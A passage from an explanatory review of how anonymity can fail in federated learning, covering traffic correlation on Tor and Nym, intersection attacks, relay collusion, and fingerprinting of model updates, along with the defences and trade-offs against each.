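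Matching connections is also harder in practice because observers miss packets and see unrelated connections that look alike, for instance when several people visit the same website. In *RECTor*, Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for these conditions that found up to 60% more true pairs than earlier methods when such noise was high.

### The German investigations

In September 2024, the German public broadcaster NDR reported that police and prosecutors had used timing analysis to identify Tor users. NDR said they had monitored Tor relays, in some cases for months, and had identified an administrator of the child abuse forum Boystown who used the messaging program Ricochet. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, examined documents from the investigation and concluded that the authorities had carried out such attacks repeatedly and successfully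 against selected users.

The Tor Project, which develops the software, replied that it had not seen the documents. From what it knew, the user had been running an old version of Ricochet that lacked a later protection, which makes it harder to discover a user's first relay. It said people could still browse the web safely with Tor.

The two accounts are compatible. Ricochet makes each user reachable through Tor, so others can send messages to a target and wait for the traffic to appear, which an attacker cannot do to someone who is only browsing. Investigators looking for one person also don't have to sort through millions of pairs. But without a count of failed attempts, we can't tell much from the case about how often timing analysis works.

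### Matching traffic through a mix network

Mix networks are meant to prevent this kind of matching. *MixMatch* (Oldenburg, Juarez et al., 2024) tested how well Nym does so. One coauthor, Claudia Diaz, is Nym's chief scientist. The attacker runs the gateways through which two parties connect, but only records traffic, and tries to tell whether the two are exchanging a file. The main tests assume that neither party communicates with anyone else.

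Nym's default settings made matching much harder than on Tor, even in an idealised network that lost no packets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a neural network found about 60% of the true pairs from 100 packets, and a statistical test based on Nym's known delays found 47%. Changing the settings had large effects:

| Nym setting | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Default, idealised network | 47–60% of true pairs found, 1% of false pairs accepted |
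| No loop cover traffic | Similar share found, with only slightly more than one false pair in a million accepted |
| Shorter delay at each mix | Up to 100% found at 1% |
| Longer delay at each mix | About 13% found at 1% |
| Default, live network | 26–28% found at 1% |

Cover traffic therefore made a large difference here, even though Feng and colleagues' attack on UnlinkableDFL did only slightly better than chance without it. The attacks and networks differ, so one result does not refute the other. Matching was harder on the live network because packets were sometimes lost and their delays varied, which the attack did not allow for. At the rates from the live network, about 22% of accepted pairs would be correct in a group of 100 candidates.

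The attack assumes that two parties talk only to each other, but a training server communicates with many clients at once. The attack remained partly effective in a simulation with three parties, but that setting is much smaller than a server with 100 clients.

*Shift Your Shape* (Oldenburg, Juarez and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, covers matching mixnet traffic by its shape and defending against it. In *Traffic confirmation against Nym*, a thread on Nym's forum, a user summarises the result as matching almost 100% of pairs. The post gives no false-positive rate, so this result can't be compared with the earlier figures. A reply says that Nym plans to let users configure their delays, as the paper recommends.

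### What changes when the traffic is model updates

These measurements on Tor and Nym come from web browsing and file downloads. Nasr and colleagues argue that DeepCorr would work on any Tor traffic, but they collected only web traffic. Any conclusions about federated learning are therefore inferences from other kinds of traffic.

Model updates would probably be easier to match because they are long and there are fewer candidates. The 51-megabyte update in Li and colleagues' tests is more than 50 times as much data as DeepCorr needed to reach 96%. The server already sees one end of every connection, so if it cooperates with a provider, they need only the client's end. If they also know which 100 hospitals are in the study, they can ignore everyone else's traffic, which largely removes the base-rate problem, as the last column of the first table suggests.

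However, updates in one training round look more alike than web pages do. Each test connection in Oh and colleagues' main experiment went to a different website, whereas all clients in a training round send files of the same size to the same server. If the clients start uploading at the same time, their uploads may be hard to tell apart. Shmatikov and Wang's simulation assumed that all connections started at the same time, which they thought unrealistic for web traffic, but the assumption is more realistic for synchronised training.

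However, hospitals finish training at different times, and their connections differ in speed. Shmatikov and Wang warn that comparing the start and end times of connections may be very effective. In a system like TorMentor, where clients do not wait for one another, the start time alone might identify a client.

### Narrowing the candidates over several rounds

An observer can also identify a client without following any packets through the network. Suppose eight hospitals, A to H, use a perfect mix network, so that within a round every participant is equally likely to have sent any given update. The server receives one update per round from "client 12" and wants to know which hospital that is. An observer of the hospitals' connections tells the server who took part:

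| Round | Hospitals that sent an update | Remaining candidates for client 12 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, E, G | A, B, C, E, G | 2.3 bits |
| 2 | A, C, D, G, H | A, C, G | 1.6 bits |
| 3 | A, B, D, F, H | A | 0 bits |

Only hospital A took part in all three rounds, so it must be client 12. This is called an intersection attack. The mix network hid who sent each message within a round, but an observer could still identify A by combining the records from all three. The attack works on any network design, as long as the observer can see who sends and knows roughly when each message will arrive.

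It also requires a way to tell that the three updates came from the same client, which the pseudonym provides here. If the updates carried no pseudonym and nothing in their content linked them, the server would have three separate sets of five candidates and no reason to compare them.

How fast the candidates run out depends on how often clients take part. If each of the other $N-1$ clients joins a round independently with probability $q$, the expected number of them still under suspicion after $k$ rounds is

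$$(N-1)\,q^k .$$

With 10,000 clients and 1% chosen per round, on average about 100 other candidates remain after the first round, one after the second and 0.01 after the third. Random sampling, which federated averaging uses to save bandwidth, therefore makes this attack much faster. With eight hospitals that each take part 90% of the time, the expected number of other candidates falls below one after about 19 rounds. If every client takes part in every round, the observer learns nothing from this attack.

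Statistical disclosure attacks, which George Danezis proposed in 2003, use averages rather than strict elimination. In the original version, an observer tries to learn whom a person writes to by comparing who receives messages when that person is sending with who receives them at other times. In federated learning, every client writes to the same server, so the observer already knows the recipient, but the same reasoning can link a client to a kind of update.

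Suppose the updates in the example carry no pseudonyms, but the server sees signs of a disease outbreak in two updates in round 1, two in round 2 and one in round 3. Hospitals C and G both took part in the first two rounds and missed the third, so either could account for the drop. Three rounds are only enough for the server to suspect one of them, since the number may also vary by chance. Over hundreds of rounds this variation averages out, and rounds in which only one of the hospitals took part would help to tell the two apart.

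Chaum's remedy of sending dummy messages when there is nothing real to send would help here too. But phones run out of battery and hospitals have network failures, and each absence gives the observer some information. Shmatikov and Wang conjecture that no real system can prevent long-term attacks, because that would require perfectly synchronised cover traffic.

### The anonymity trilemma

Cover traffic also uses bandwidth, and added delay slows delivery. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2018) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that a network can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead.

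The analysis assumes an observer who sees every link. Time passes in steps, and the network must deliver each message within $\ell$ steps. On average, each of the $N$ users sends $\beta$ dummy messages per step. In the simplest case, the users take turns, so exactly one real message enters the network in each step. The observer knows that a particular message came from one of two users and must identify the sender. Strong anonymity means that the observer's advantage over guessing is negligible.

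A message that arrives now must have entered within the last $\ell$ steps. In that time, $\ell$ real messages and about $\beta N\ell$ dummies entered. If the other suspect sent none of them, the observer knows the answer. The probability that the other suspect did send something is at most about

$$\frac{\ell+\beta N\ell}{N-1},$$

and strong anonymity requires this to be practically 1. When the delay is shorter than $N$ steps and the users together send at least one dummy per step, it follows that strong anonymity is impossible if

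$$2\ell\beta<1,$$

apart from a correction that becomes vanishingly small as the security requirement gets stricter.

With 10,001 users, a maximum delay of ten steps and no dummy messages, the other suspect provides cover with a probability of only 0.1%. Raising that to 100% takes 999 dummies for every real message. If the maximum delay is 100 steps, it takes 99, and at 1,000 steps it takes nine. A designer can trade delay for bandwidth but cannot make both small.

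The bound is a minimum requirement, and a network that meets it may still be insecure. It does not rule out weaker guarantees, or protection against an observer who sees only some of the links, which Tor aims for. The requirements become stricter when relays cooperate with the observer.

Synchronised training differs from the simplest case because many clients send real updates at once. If all clients took part, anonymity within one round would need little extra traffic. But if the server samples 1% of 10,000 clients, the other 9,900 would have to send dummy updates to prevent an intersection attack. At 51 megabytes per update, that is about 505 gigabytes of dummy traffic per round.

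## What if the attacker runs the relays or many of the clients?

The operator of a single proxy knows who sent what, while an outside observer has to infer it from timing and volume. If the operator gives its logs to the training server, the clients lose all anonymity.

Oblivious HTTP divides this knowledge between a relay, which sees addresses, and a gateway, which sees updates. The division holds only as long as the two don't share this information. Thomson and Wood write that the client has to trust the relay not to pass on its address. Nothing in the protocol would reveal a breach, because a hospital's software would receive the same replies whether or not the relay gave its address to the gateway.

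### What keeps two operators from colluding?

Designers usually rely on separate ownership. Damie and colleagues count servers as independent only if different organisations control them, so one company's machines in three countries are not independent. A separate relay operator may have other customers and a reputation to protect, but it is also likely to have a business relationship with the gateway's operator. Thousands of requests from a single address look like an attack, so Thomson and Wood expect that the gateway may need an agreement with the relay to let them through. In return, the gateway's operator may want the relay to control abusive clients.

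Even legitimate cooperation between the relay and the gateway can reveal information about clients. If the relay blocks clients that send too many requests, the gateway learns that the remaining requests come from clients the relay considers well behaved, which shrinks the anonymity set. The gateway may also report suspicious requests to the relay. Thomson and Wood warn that a relay acting on such reports could expose a client, by accident or on purpose.

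A contract can forbid relay operators from sharing logs, and an auditor can check that the relays keep none. But clients can enforce a contract only if they discover the breach, and an audit covers only the period it examines. Deleting logs quickly is more reliable because the operator then has nothing to hand over, but it doesn't prevent the operator or an intruder from starting to record later.

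Relay operators can face legal penalties for sharing logs, but they can also be legally required to share them. In the best-documented attack on Tor, investigators obtained a user's IP address by subpoenaing the researchers who had run the relays.

### The chance of a dishonest path

Using more relays reduces the need to trust any one of them. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $c$ of the relays, and a client picks each of the $K$ relays on its path independently and at random. Feng and colleagues give the probability that the attacker controls the whole path as

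$$c^K .$$

If a fifth of the relays are dishonest and a path uses three, the chance that all three are dishonest is $0.2^3=0.008$, or 0.8%. If $c$ is the attacker's share of the relays, the risk in Tor is closer to $c^2$, or 4% in this example, because an attacker who runs the first and last relays can match the traffic entering and leaving the path without the middle one. If clients prefer fast relays, $c$ is the attacker's share of the relays' total capacity, not of their number.

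Small risks add up over a long training run. If a client sends 1,000 updates, each over a new three-relay path, about eight on average will travel entirely through dishonest relays. The chance that none does is about 0.03%.

A large update could have the same problem in a single round. Li and colleagues' 51-megabyte model would fill about 5,300 packets, and if each took its own route, about 42 of them would pass through only dishonest relays. If the server can tell which packets belong to the same update, any one of those 42 would identify the sender. Sending all the packets along one route reduces the risk to 0.8%, but gives anyone watching both ends a much longer stream to match.

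The formula is less accurate for UnlinkableDFL, where packets can travel only between neighbouring clients. Every UnlinkableDFL client is also a relay, so an attacker who enrols fake clients also gains relays. The dishonest relays in Feng and colleagues' test helped the attacker only slightly, but they followed the protocol and only shared what they saw.

Dropping traffic can help an attacker because clients try again when a connection fails. Nikita Borisov and colleagues analysed this attack, known as selective denial of service, in 2007. Suppose a fifth of Tor's relays are dishonest and refuse every connection that they cannot observe at both ends. Of all first attempts, 4% have dishonest relays at both ends and 51.2% have no dishonest relay at all. The rest fail, and the clients choose new paths. Among the connections that work, the attacker can observe both ends of

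$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.8^3}\approx7.2\% .$$

If half the relays are dishonest, the figure rises from 25% to 67%. But this attack is easy to notice, because almost 45% of attempts would fail even with a fifth of the relays dishonest. Clients can avoid relays that fail often, and the loop messages in Loopix can reveal that someone is dropping packets.

### The 2014 attack on Tor

Between January and July 2014, about 115 relays took part in an attack on people who ran or visited Tor's hidden services (*Tor security advisory*, written for the Tor Project by Roger Dingledine under the handle arma, 2014). These relays held about 6.4% of the network's capacity for entry guards, the relays that clients use as their first hop.

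Some of the attackers' relays served as directories, which clients consult to find a hidden service, and added a hidden signal to the traffic returning to the client. Others served as entry guards and detected the signal. The guard had the client's address and the signal contained the name of the service, so the attackers could link the two with far more confidence than from timing alone.

According to arma, the attackers could learn that someone had looked up a particular service, but probably not whether they visited it. The Tor Project found no evidence that the attackers ran any exit relays, the last relays on paths to ordinary websites, so it considered an attack on normal browsing less likely. It did not know how much data the attackers had kept or whether it had found all their relays. The signal also put users at risk from other relay operators, because any operator who received it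 could read the name of the service.

A US court later confirmed that the operation had identified at least one user. *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016), from a criminal case about the online drug market Silk Road 2.0, states that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute identified the defendant's address while doing research on Tor with funding from the Department of Defense. The technology news site Motherboard reported that investigators obtained the address by subpoena. A search warrant in the case mentioned about 78 addresses that had visited the market's section for sellers. Motherboard also linked the operation to cases against other suspects, but nobody has published a total.

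The judge rejected the argument that the identification was an unlawful search. The judge reasoned that Tor users have no reasonable expectation of keeping their addresses private, because they have to reveal them to strangers who run relays. Under that reasoning, US constitutional law would not protect a client if a relay recorded its address.

The Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* alleged that the FBI had paid the university at least $1 million, but this remains unproven. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate, and Motherboard described it as unsubstantiated.

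### Entry guards and relay vetting

At the time of the attack, each Tor client used three entry guards. If a client chose them independently, the chance that at least one belonged to the attackers was $1-0.936^3$, or about 18%, and that chance grew as the client replaced its guards. *Tor Weekly News* (2014) announced that one of the Tor Project's responses was to prepare clients to use a single guard. With one guard, the initial risk would have been 6.4%.

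Keeping the same guard for a long time also helps. Suppose the attacker holds 10% of the capacity at each end of the network, and the watch in the sleep study sends its sixty updates on separate days. If the watch chose new relays every day, the attacker would control both ends at least once with probability $1-0.99^{60}$, or 45%. With one fixed guard, the risk is about 10%, because the attacker can succeed only if it runs that guard.

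The drawback is that a client with a dishonest guard is much worse off, since the attacker could expect to observe both ends of the connection for about six of the sixty updates. Even an honest guard could build a record of when the watch was online, which someone might later demand or steal.

Vetting is meant to keep dishonest relays out altogether. In 2014 Tor's scanner reported the attacker's relays when they joined, but the project decided that they made up too small a share of the network to matter. After the attack, the project formed a group to examine suspicious relays more closely.

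A larger operation nevertheless lasted for years. In 2021 a researcher known as nusenu reported that a group labelled KAX17 had been running Tor relays since at least 2017, with more than 900 at its peak. Nusenu estimated that a client's chance of using one of the group's relays peaked at 16% for the first relay, 35% for the middle relay and 5% for the last, or exit, relay. If those peaks had coincided, the group would have run both the first and last relays in about 0.8% of ordinary connections. The Tor Project removed hundreds of the relays that autumn. Nusenu suspected that the group was trying to identify users, partly because it ran so few exit relays, the ones useful for tampering with web traffic. But nobody has publicly established who ran the relays or whether they identified anyone.

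Stricter vetting conflicts with Tor's need for many operators in many places. As arma notes, it is hard to encourage that diversity while keeping every bad relay out. A hospital consortium can vet relays more easily, since its members know one another and each can run one. But it will have far fewer relays than Tor, and a single court order might cover several of them.

### Fake clients and blocked messages

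An attacker can also reduce anonymity by controlling which other messages are mixed with the victim's. Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson described two ways to do this in their 2002 comparison of mixes. In a flooding attack, the attacker sends most of the messages in a batch and can recognise them when they come out. If 99 of 100 messages are the attacker's, the remaining one must be the victim's. In a trickle attack, the attacker instead holds back everyone else's messages.

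Even an attacker who sends only some of the messages weakens anonymity. If the attacker sends 90 of the 100 messages, the anonymity set falls to ten, and the entropy halves from 6.6 to 3.3 bits. The attack also weakens differential privacy. In the earlier example with 10,000 reports and $\varepsilon_0=1$, an attacker who sent 9,000 of them would raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.21 to 0.57.

A training server would be unusually well placed to carry out both attacks. In federated averaging, it chooses the clients for each round and can close the round before slower updates arrive. A malicious server could therefore fill a round with its own clients and one real hospital, and the relays might not detect the attack.

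Requiring clients to log in would keep out some fake clients but also identify the real ones, so Damie and colleagues recommend anonymous authentication for mix networks. A client proves that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. This makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many clients. But whoever approves the members can still approve fake ones, so the hospitals gain little if the training server does the approving.

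A minimum batch size is another partial defence. Many shufflers can produce an output even when most clients send nothing, and Damie and colleagues warn against publishing it if too few messages remain. But the shuffler counts fake messages too, so the minimum guarantees some honest messages only if the number of fakes is limited to less than the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 100 messages and at most 60 can be fake, at least 40 must be honest. A minimum also allows an attacker to halt the training by blocking enough clients.

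Dishonest clients may also send reports without the required noise, which leaves less noise to hide everyone else's reports. Damie and colleagues describe work on cryptographic proofs that a client generated its noise correctly. Even with such a proof, a colluding client doesn't help hide other clients' reports, because it can tell the server which report it sent.

### Shuffling that others can check

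Relays that drop messages shrink the honest crowd, just as fake clients do, and most mix networks cannot prevent it. In a verifiable shuffle, each server commits in advance to a secret random order, then gives the other servers a zero-knowledge proof that it followed this order, without revealing the order itself. A server that dropped, changed or added a message could not produce a valid proof.

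This protects the messages only from the shuffling servers. Someone who controls a client's internet connection can still block its message before it reaches them. The proof also doesn't show that a server kept its shuffle order secret. If all the servers share their orders with the attacker, every proof will still be valid but nobody will be anonymous, so at least one server must be honest.

Model updates are also too long for the classic verifiable shuffles. Their computing work grows with the cube of message length, so a message ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. Damie and colleagues advise against these shuffles for messages of even a few kilobytes.

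Other designs let several servers shuffle messages that none of them can read. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy*, criticise earlier work on the shuffle model for assuming that nobody colludes. One of the methods they describe works like this with five shufflers:

1. Each client splits its report into five random shares and sends one to each shuffler. Nobody can read the report without all five.
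2. Three of the shufflers, called hiders, take over the shares held by the other two. The hiders rearrange everything in an order that only they know.
3. They divide the result into new shares for all five shufflers.
4. A different group of three repeats the process, until all ten possible groups have had a turn.

No two colluding shufflers can work out the final order, because one of the ten rounds left them both out, but any three can, because every round included at least one of them. The number of rounds rises quickly as shufflers are added, and seven shufflers need 35. A simple chain of five mixes would tolerate four colluders, but any one of the five could drop messages.

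A similar trade-off arises in Damie and colleagues' example of ten hospitals training a diagnostic model with updates of a few megabytes. They recommend Blinder, a protocol in which the hospitals' servers shuffle the updates together and can use graphics processors to speed up the work. Blinder guarantees that no update goes missing, but only if fewer than a quarter of the servers are malicious, so at least eight of the ten hospitals must be honest. Clarion, a related protocol, preserves anonymity with just one honest server but doesn't guarantee that every message arrives.

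Damie and colleagues found no fully satisfactory option for a company that wants to run everything itself. A single server with trusted hardware, such as Prochlo, comes closest, but researchers have argued that recent attacks on such hardware make Prochlo insecure.

### What survives full collusion

If the server, all the relays and all the other clients share everything they know, they can trace each message back to its sender, so the remaining client has no anonymity. Splitting values into shares doesn't help, because colluders who know which shares came from that client can add them up to recover its value. Secure aggregation also fails, because the other clients can subtract their own values from the total.

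The only protection left is the noise that the client added before sending anything. Wang and colleagues note that local differential privacy still protects each user when the server is malicious, but how much depends on $\varepsilon_0$. If an attacker starts out 50% confident in a guess about a client's data, the limit on that confidence after one update is 73% with $\varepsilon_0=1$, 95% with $\varepsilon_0=3$, and more than 99.999% with $\varepsilon_0=12$.

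A hospital that wants protection against full collusion must therefore add as much noise as it would without a shuffler, and so loses the accuracy that shuffling was meant to gain.

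## Can an update identify its sender by its content?

An anonymous channel can hide the address an update came from, but it delivers the update's contents unchanged. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argued in 2020 that hiding the address is enough to protect privacy when clients' data contain no direct identifiers, such as names or pictures. In their view, other attributes are sensitive because an attacker could combine one client's values into a profile, which is impossible if the attacker cannot link updates. The approach is attractive because the server gets exact updates without losing accuracy to added noise or needing the extra communication that secure aggregation requires.

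This argument applies better to the watch in the sleep study than to a hospital. One update from the watch might cover a single night, which reveals little until someone links it to other nights. A hospital's update can summarise thousands of patients, so it is already a profile of the hospital. In both cases, the argument also depends on updates being unlinkable once they carry no address or pseudonym. They can still be linked if a client's updates share a recurring pattern, called a fingerprint, that makes them resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's.

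### Why uneven data leave a fingerprint

Many of a neural network's parameters belong to linear layers. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant, giving $y=Wx+b$. To improve the weights, the client calculates how its prediction error $L$ changes with each of them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}.$$

Each record's contribution to the update is therefore an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, and the input depends on the client's data.

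Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the inputs respond to signs of heart disease and lung disease. For a typical patient at a heart clinic, $x=(4,1)$. If the error signal is 0.5, the gradient is (2, 0.5). By the next round the model has improved and the signal is 0.3, so the gradient shrinks to (1.2, 0.3) but keeps the same direction. A lung clinic with $x=(1,4)$ produces gradients that point in a different direction. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 1 between the heart clinic's two gradients and 0.47 between a heart clinic gradient and a lung clinic gradient.

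Real updates average over many records, and a layer's inputs change as the model changes, so no client's updates keep exactly the same direction. But clients with different data continue to send updates that differ in direction. If all the clinics had the same mix of patients, their updates would have the same direction on average, and the remaining differences would be random and would not recur.

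In *IntraShuffler*, Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026) tested whether a server could match updates from different rounds, using a standard set of small photographs. They gave clients either the same mix of subjects or very different mixes, keeping the amount of data and the privacy noise the same. The server did no better than chance when the mixes were the same, but it matched 42% correctly when they were different, and still 31% after a shuffler had removed the names.

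The risk is also uneven. *FinP* points out that the people most exposed to source inference are often those whose attributes or behaviour make them outliers. In a consortium of general hospitals, the one cancer centre would probably send the easiest updates to recognise, so the attack's average success rate across all the hospitals would understate the centre's risk.

### Grouping updates that carry no names

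Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues showed in 2018 that updates reflect a user's habits closely enough to identify the user's device, if the attacker has some other data from that user. *Fingerprint Attack* (Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, 2023) describes an attack that does not need such data. The server follows the protocol, receives only shuffled updates and sorts them into groups by similarity, but it does not learn which user each group belongs to.

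The clients in the experiments trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 for ten rounds, and all clients took part in every round. In one test, each client had newsgroup posts on a single topic. In the other, each had one speaker's lines from a collection of dialogues.

Xu and colleagues measured success by purity, the share of updates that come from the most frequent client in their group. Random grouping scores higher than one might expect, because even a random group has a most frequent client.

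| Each client's data | Clients | Purity of the best-performing method | Purity of random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| One topic | 20 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| One speaker | 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| One speaker | 20 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| One speaker | 70 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The table shows results for the method that did best overall, though another method reached 0.63 with three speakers. The server perfectly grouped updates from clients that each had a single topic, which is an extreme case of uneven data. Speakers were harder to tell apart. Still, increasing their number from 3 to 70 hardly lowered the purity, even though it made random grouping much worse, so adding clients in this range gave each one little extra protection.

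The perfect score is partly due to the training settings. In the main tests, the server changed the shared model very little between rounds, which keeps a client's successive updates similar. When Xu and colleagues let the model change a hundred times faster, purity for the 20 topics fell from 1.00 to 0.53. They expect the risk to rise towards the end of training, when developers often slow these changes.

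The method also relies on each client sending exactly one update in every round. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well if the server samples clients at random. The two methods they tried without this condition were much weaker, with purities of 0.10 and 0.25 for the 20 topics. The model was also small, with four layers compared with twelve in the smallest published GPT-2.

An attacker can use a group of updates linked to the same sender even without knowing the sender's name. Xu and colleagues mention that a user's name might leak from one update and their home address from another. The group can also replace the pseudonym in an intersection attack like the one that identified hospital A as client 12. Linking updates undermines the privacy calculations for shuffling over many rounds, and it lets the server build the profile that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expected unlinking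 to prevent.

### Putting a name to an update

An attacker with some reference material can also identify the sender. Feng and colleagues tested this in UnlinkableDFL, the system in which clients act as mixes for one another. The attacker was a client that received and decrypted other clients' fragments in the normal way and compared later fragments with a full update it had from the first round.

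On strongly uneven data, this client identified the correct sender for 95–99% of full updates. On nearly even data, it still succeeded about 44% of the time. In the main traffic test, which used the same nearly even split, an observer of every link identified the sender in only 8% of cases, no better than chance. The content of the updates therefore revealed much of what the mix network hid. Feng and colleagues present the content test as marking the limit of their guarantee, which covers only network traffic.

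In *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026) considered a server with a different kind of reference. They agree that shuffling stops source inference by hiding whose update best fits a given record, provided the server knows nothing else about the clients.

They argue this is a lot to assume. For example, a pharmaceutical company that runs the server might know some of a hospital's patients. Those patients need not be in the training data, as long as they resemble the ones who are. A model trained at that hospital will usually make better predictions for them than the other models do, so the company can recognise the hospital's update in the shuffled batch and proceed with source inference as before. If the hospital specialises in cancer, tracing a patient's record to it suggests that the patient has cancer.

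Athanasiou and colleagues tested whether several common defences prevent source inference. Techniques that reduce overfitting had virtually no effect, because they leave the differences between clients in place. Defences designed to prevent the reconstruction of training records had no effect. These tests concern a server that only reads what it receives. *Where Does This Data Come From?*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, presents a stronger form of source inference in which the server also manipulates the training.

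### How much noise does it take?

Noise can blur a fingerprint if there is enough of it. Xu and colleagues had each client limit, or clip, every training text's gradient to a maximum size $C$ and then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. They varied $C$ and $\sigma$ separately, but their results depend mostly on the product, the absolute amount of noise:

| Noise added ($\sigma C$) | Purity, 20 topics | Purity, 20 speakers |
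|---|---|---|
| None, no clipping | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| None, clipping only | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.91–0.98 |
| 75 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.24–0.25 |

In both tests, enough noise reduced the attack to nearly the level of random grouping, which scores 0.21. But clipping alone made the speakers much easier to group, probably because it kept a few unusual sentences from dominating an update. A client that clipped its gradients but added too little noise was therefore less protected than one that did neither.

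The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ did not reliably predict these results. With $\varepsilon=12.7$, the purity for speakers was 1.00, 0.98 or 0.25, depending on the clipping bound. A looser bound adds more noise but does not enlarge gradients already within it, so the noise hides them better. This $\varepsilon$ also limits only what an update reveals about a single training text, whereas the fingerprint comes from all of a client's texts together.

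With noise at $\sigma=0.5$ or $1.0$, training took roughly twelve times as long, because the model needed about three times as many rounds and each round took about four times as long. With $\sigma=1.5$, the model began to get worse after 500 rounds. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had expected something like this. They cite experiments in which noise significantly reduced accuracy even with $\varepsilon$ between 30 and 100, which is far too high for useful protection, and they conclude that strong differential privacy is incompatible with reasonable accuracy in federated learning.

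### When clients declare how much noise they add

Some systems let each client choose its own privacy level. A cautious hospital might choose $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a less cautious one $\varepsilon=8$. The clients declare their choices so the server can give more weight to less noisy updates. Riya and colleagues studied how this affects anonymity, using 200 clients and sampling 20 of them in each of 50 rounds. Most of their data were records of electricity use, and in two of the datasets each household was a client.

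Their server has the noise level of each update, and it uses older data from a similar source to train a model that removes part of the noise. It linked 76% of updates to others from the same client, compared with 18% without this step. Only a tenth of the clients took part in each round, so random sampling doesn't reliably prevent linkage, although it may weaken Xu and colleagues' method.

The server also tried to infer a household's habits from its updates, such as whether it used electricity mainly by day or by night. Its success depended heavily on the declared level:

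| Declared $\varepsilon$ | No shuffling | Whole updates shuffled | Single parameters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |

Riya and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as close to random guessing. By that standard, clients with strong noise were at little risk of being identified even without a shuffler, but adding a shuffler did not remove the risk for clients with weak noise.

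Xu and colleagues call noise a practical defence, and Riya and colleagues found that updates remained linkable despite it. The two findings are compatible. In both papers, weak noise left clients exposed and strong noise protected them. Xu and colleagues gave all clients in a test the same noise settings, and their server compared the noisy updates as they were. Riya and colleagues' server did poorly too when it worked that way, and succeeded only after removing part of the noise. It also benefited from clients that had chosen to add very little. Nobody has tested whether such a server could undo the stronger noise in Xu and colleagues' experiments. (The values of $\varepsilon$ in the two papers are not directly comparable, since Riya and colleagues count the privacy loss of each round separately.)

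Removing noise from an update cannot weaken a formal guarantee, because differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the update by any method. The bound of $e^{\varepsilon_0}/n$ from Su and colleagues, described earlier, applies to somewhat different noise, so it is only a rough guide here. With 20 clients and $\varepsilon_0=1$, an attacker could pick out a given client's update with a probability of at most 14%. With 20 clients and $\varepsilon_0$ of 3 or more, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

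The declared levels make senders easier to identify, because they stay attached to the updates after shuffling. If only four of the 20 clients have chosen $\varepsilon_0=1$, the server knows that an update with that label came from one of those four, and the bound rises from 14% to 68%. If a client chooses a level that no other client has chosen, its label identifies it in every round.

### Sending less, or mixing more finely

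A client can also reveal less by sending only part of its update. In Feng and colleagues' test on the most uneven data, sending a tenth of the fragments instead of all of them cut the accuracy of naming the sender from 97% to 52%. Accuracy in grouping one sender's fragments across rounds fell less, from 96% to 78%. A small part of an update is evidently enough to fingerprint its sender. In Xu and colleagues' language model, any one of the four layers was likewise enough to group the 20 topics perfectly.

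This weakens the protection offered by MixNN, a proxy that sends the server new updates made up of layers from different clients. Boutet and colleagues had argued that the server would find it hard to reassemble the original updates, but Athanasiou and colleagues found that it doesn't need to. The last layer usually reflects a client's data most strongly, so a server with a sample of data similar to the target's can look for the target's last layer and use averages for the other layers.

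A shuffler can also rearrange each parameter separately across clients. With three clients and a thousand parameters, the first value in an outgoing update might come from client B, the second from A and the third from C. No outgoing update comes from a single client, but the average of each parameter is unchanged. Riya and colleagues use this idea in their defence, IntraShuffler. It shuffles only among clients with the same or similar privacy levels, so that the server can still weight the updates. In the test with photographs, it reduced correct matching on uneven data from 31% to 12%. On electricity data, the forecasts were practically as accurate as with ordinary shuffling.

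IntraShuffler needs enough clients at each privacy level. If a group is too small, the shuffler merges it with its neighbour, and the server then has to give the same weight to updates with different amounts of noise. When Riya and colleagues mixed all levels in one dataset, the forecasting error rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

It is less clear how well parameter-level shuffling withstands a server that has a sample of the target's data. Riya and colleagues point out that four clients and 10,000 parameters give about $10^{6021}$ ways to reassemble an update, far too many to try. Athanasiou and colleagues' server avoids this search by using its sample to judge the last layer's parameters one at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of those parameters. They report that this remains feasible, especially when clients' data are very uneven. Riya and colleagues answer that their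 own server has no such sample and that noise would make the judgements unreliable. That seems plausible, but they support it by counting combinations rather than running the attack.

### Showing the server only sums

All these forms of shuffling still show the server numbers that individual clients sent. Athanasiou and colleagues solve this by breaking the numbers into bits before shuffling. Suppose two hospitals want to send the values 3 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary shuffling would show the server a 3 and a 5. With bits, the first hospital instead sends three ones and five zeros, and the second sends five ones and three zeros. The shuffler mixes all sixteen bits. The server can count eight ones to get the total of 8, but the values 4 and 4 or 0 and 8 would have produced the same mix of bits.

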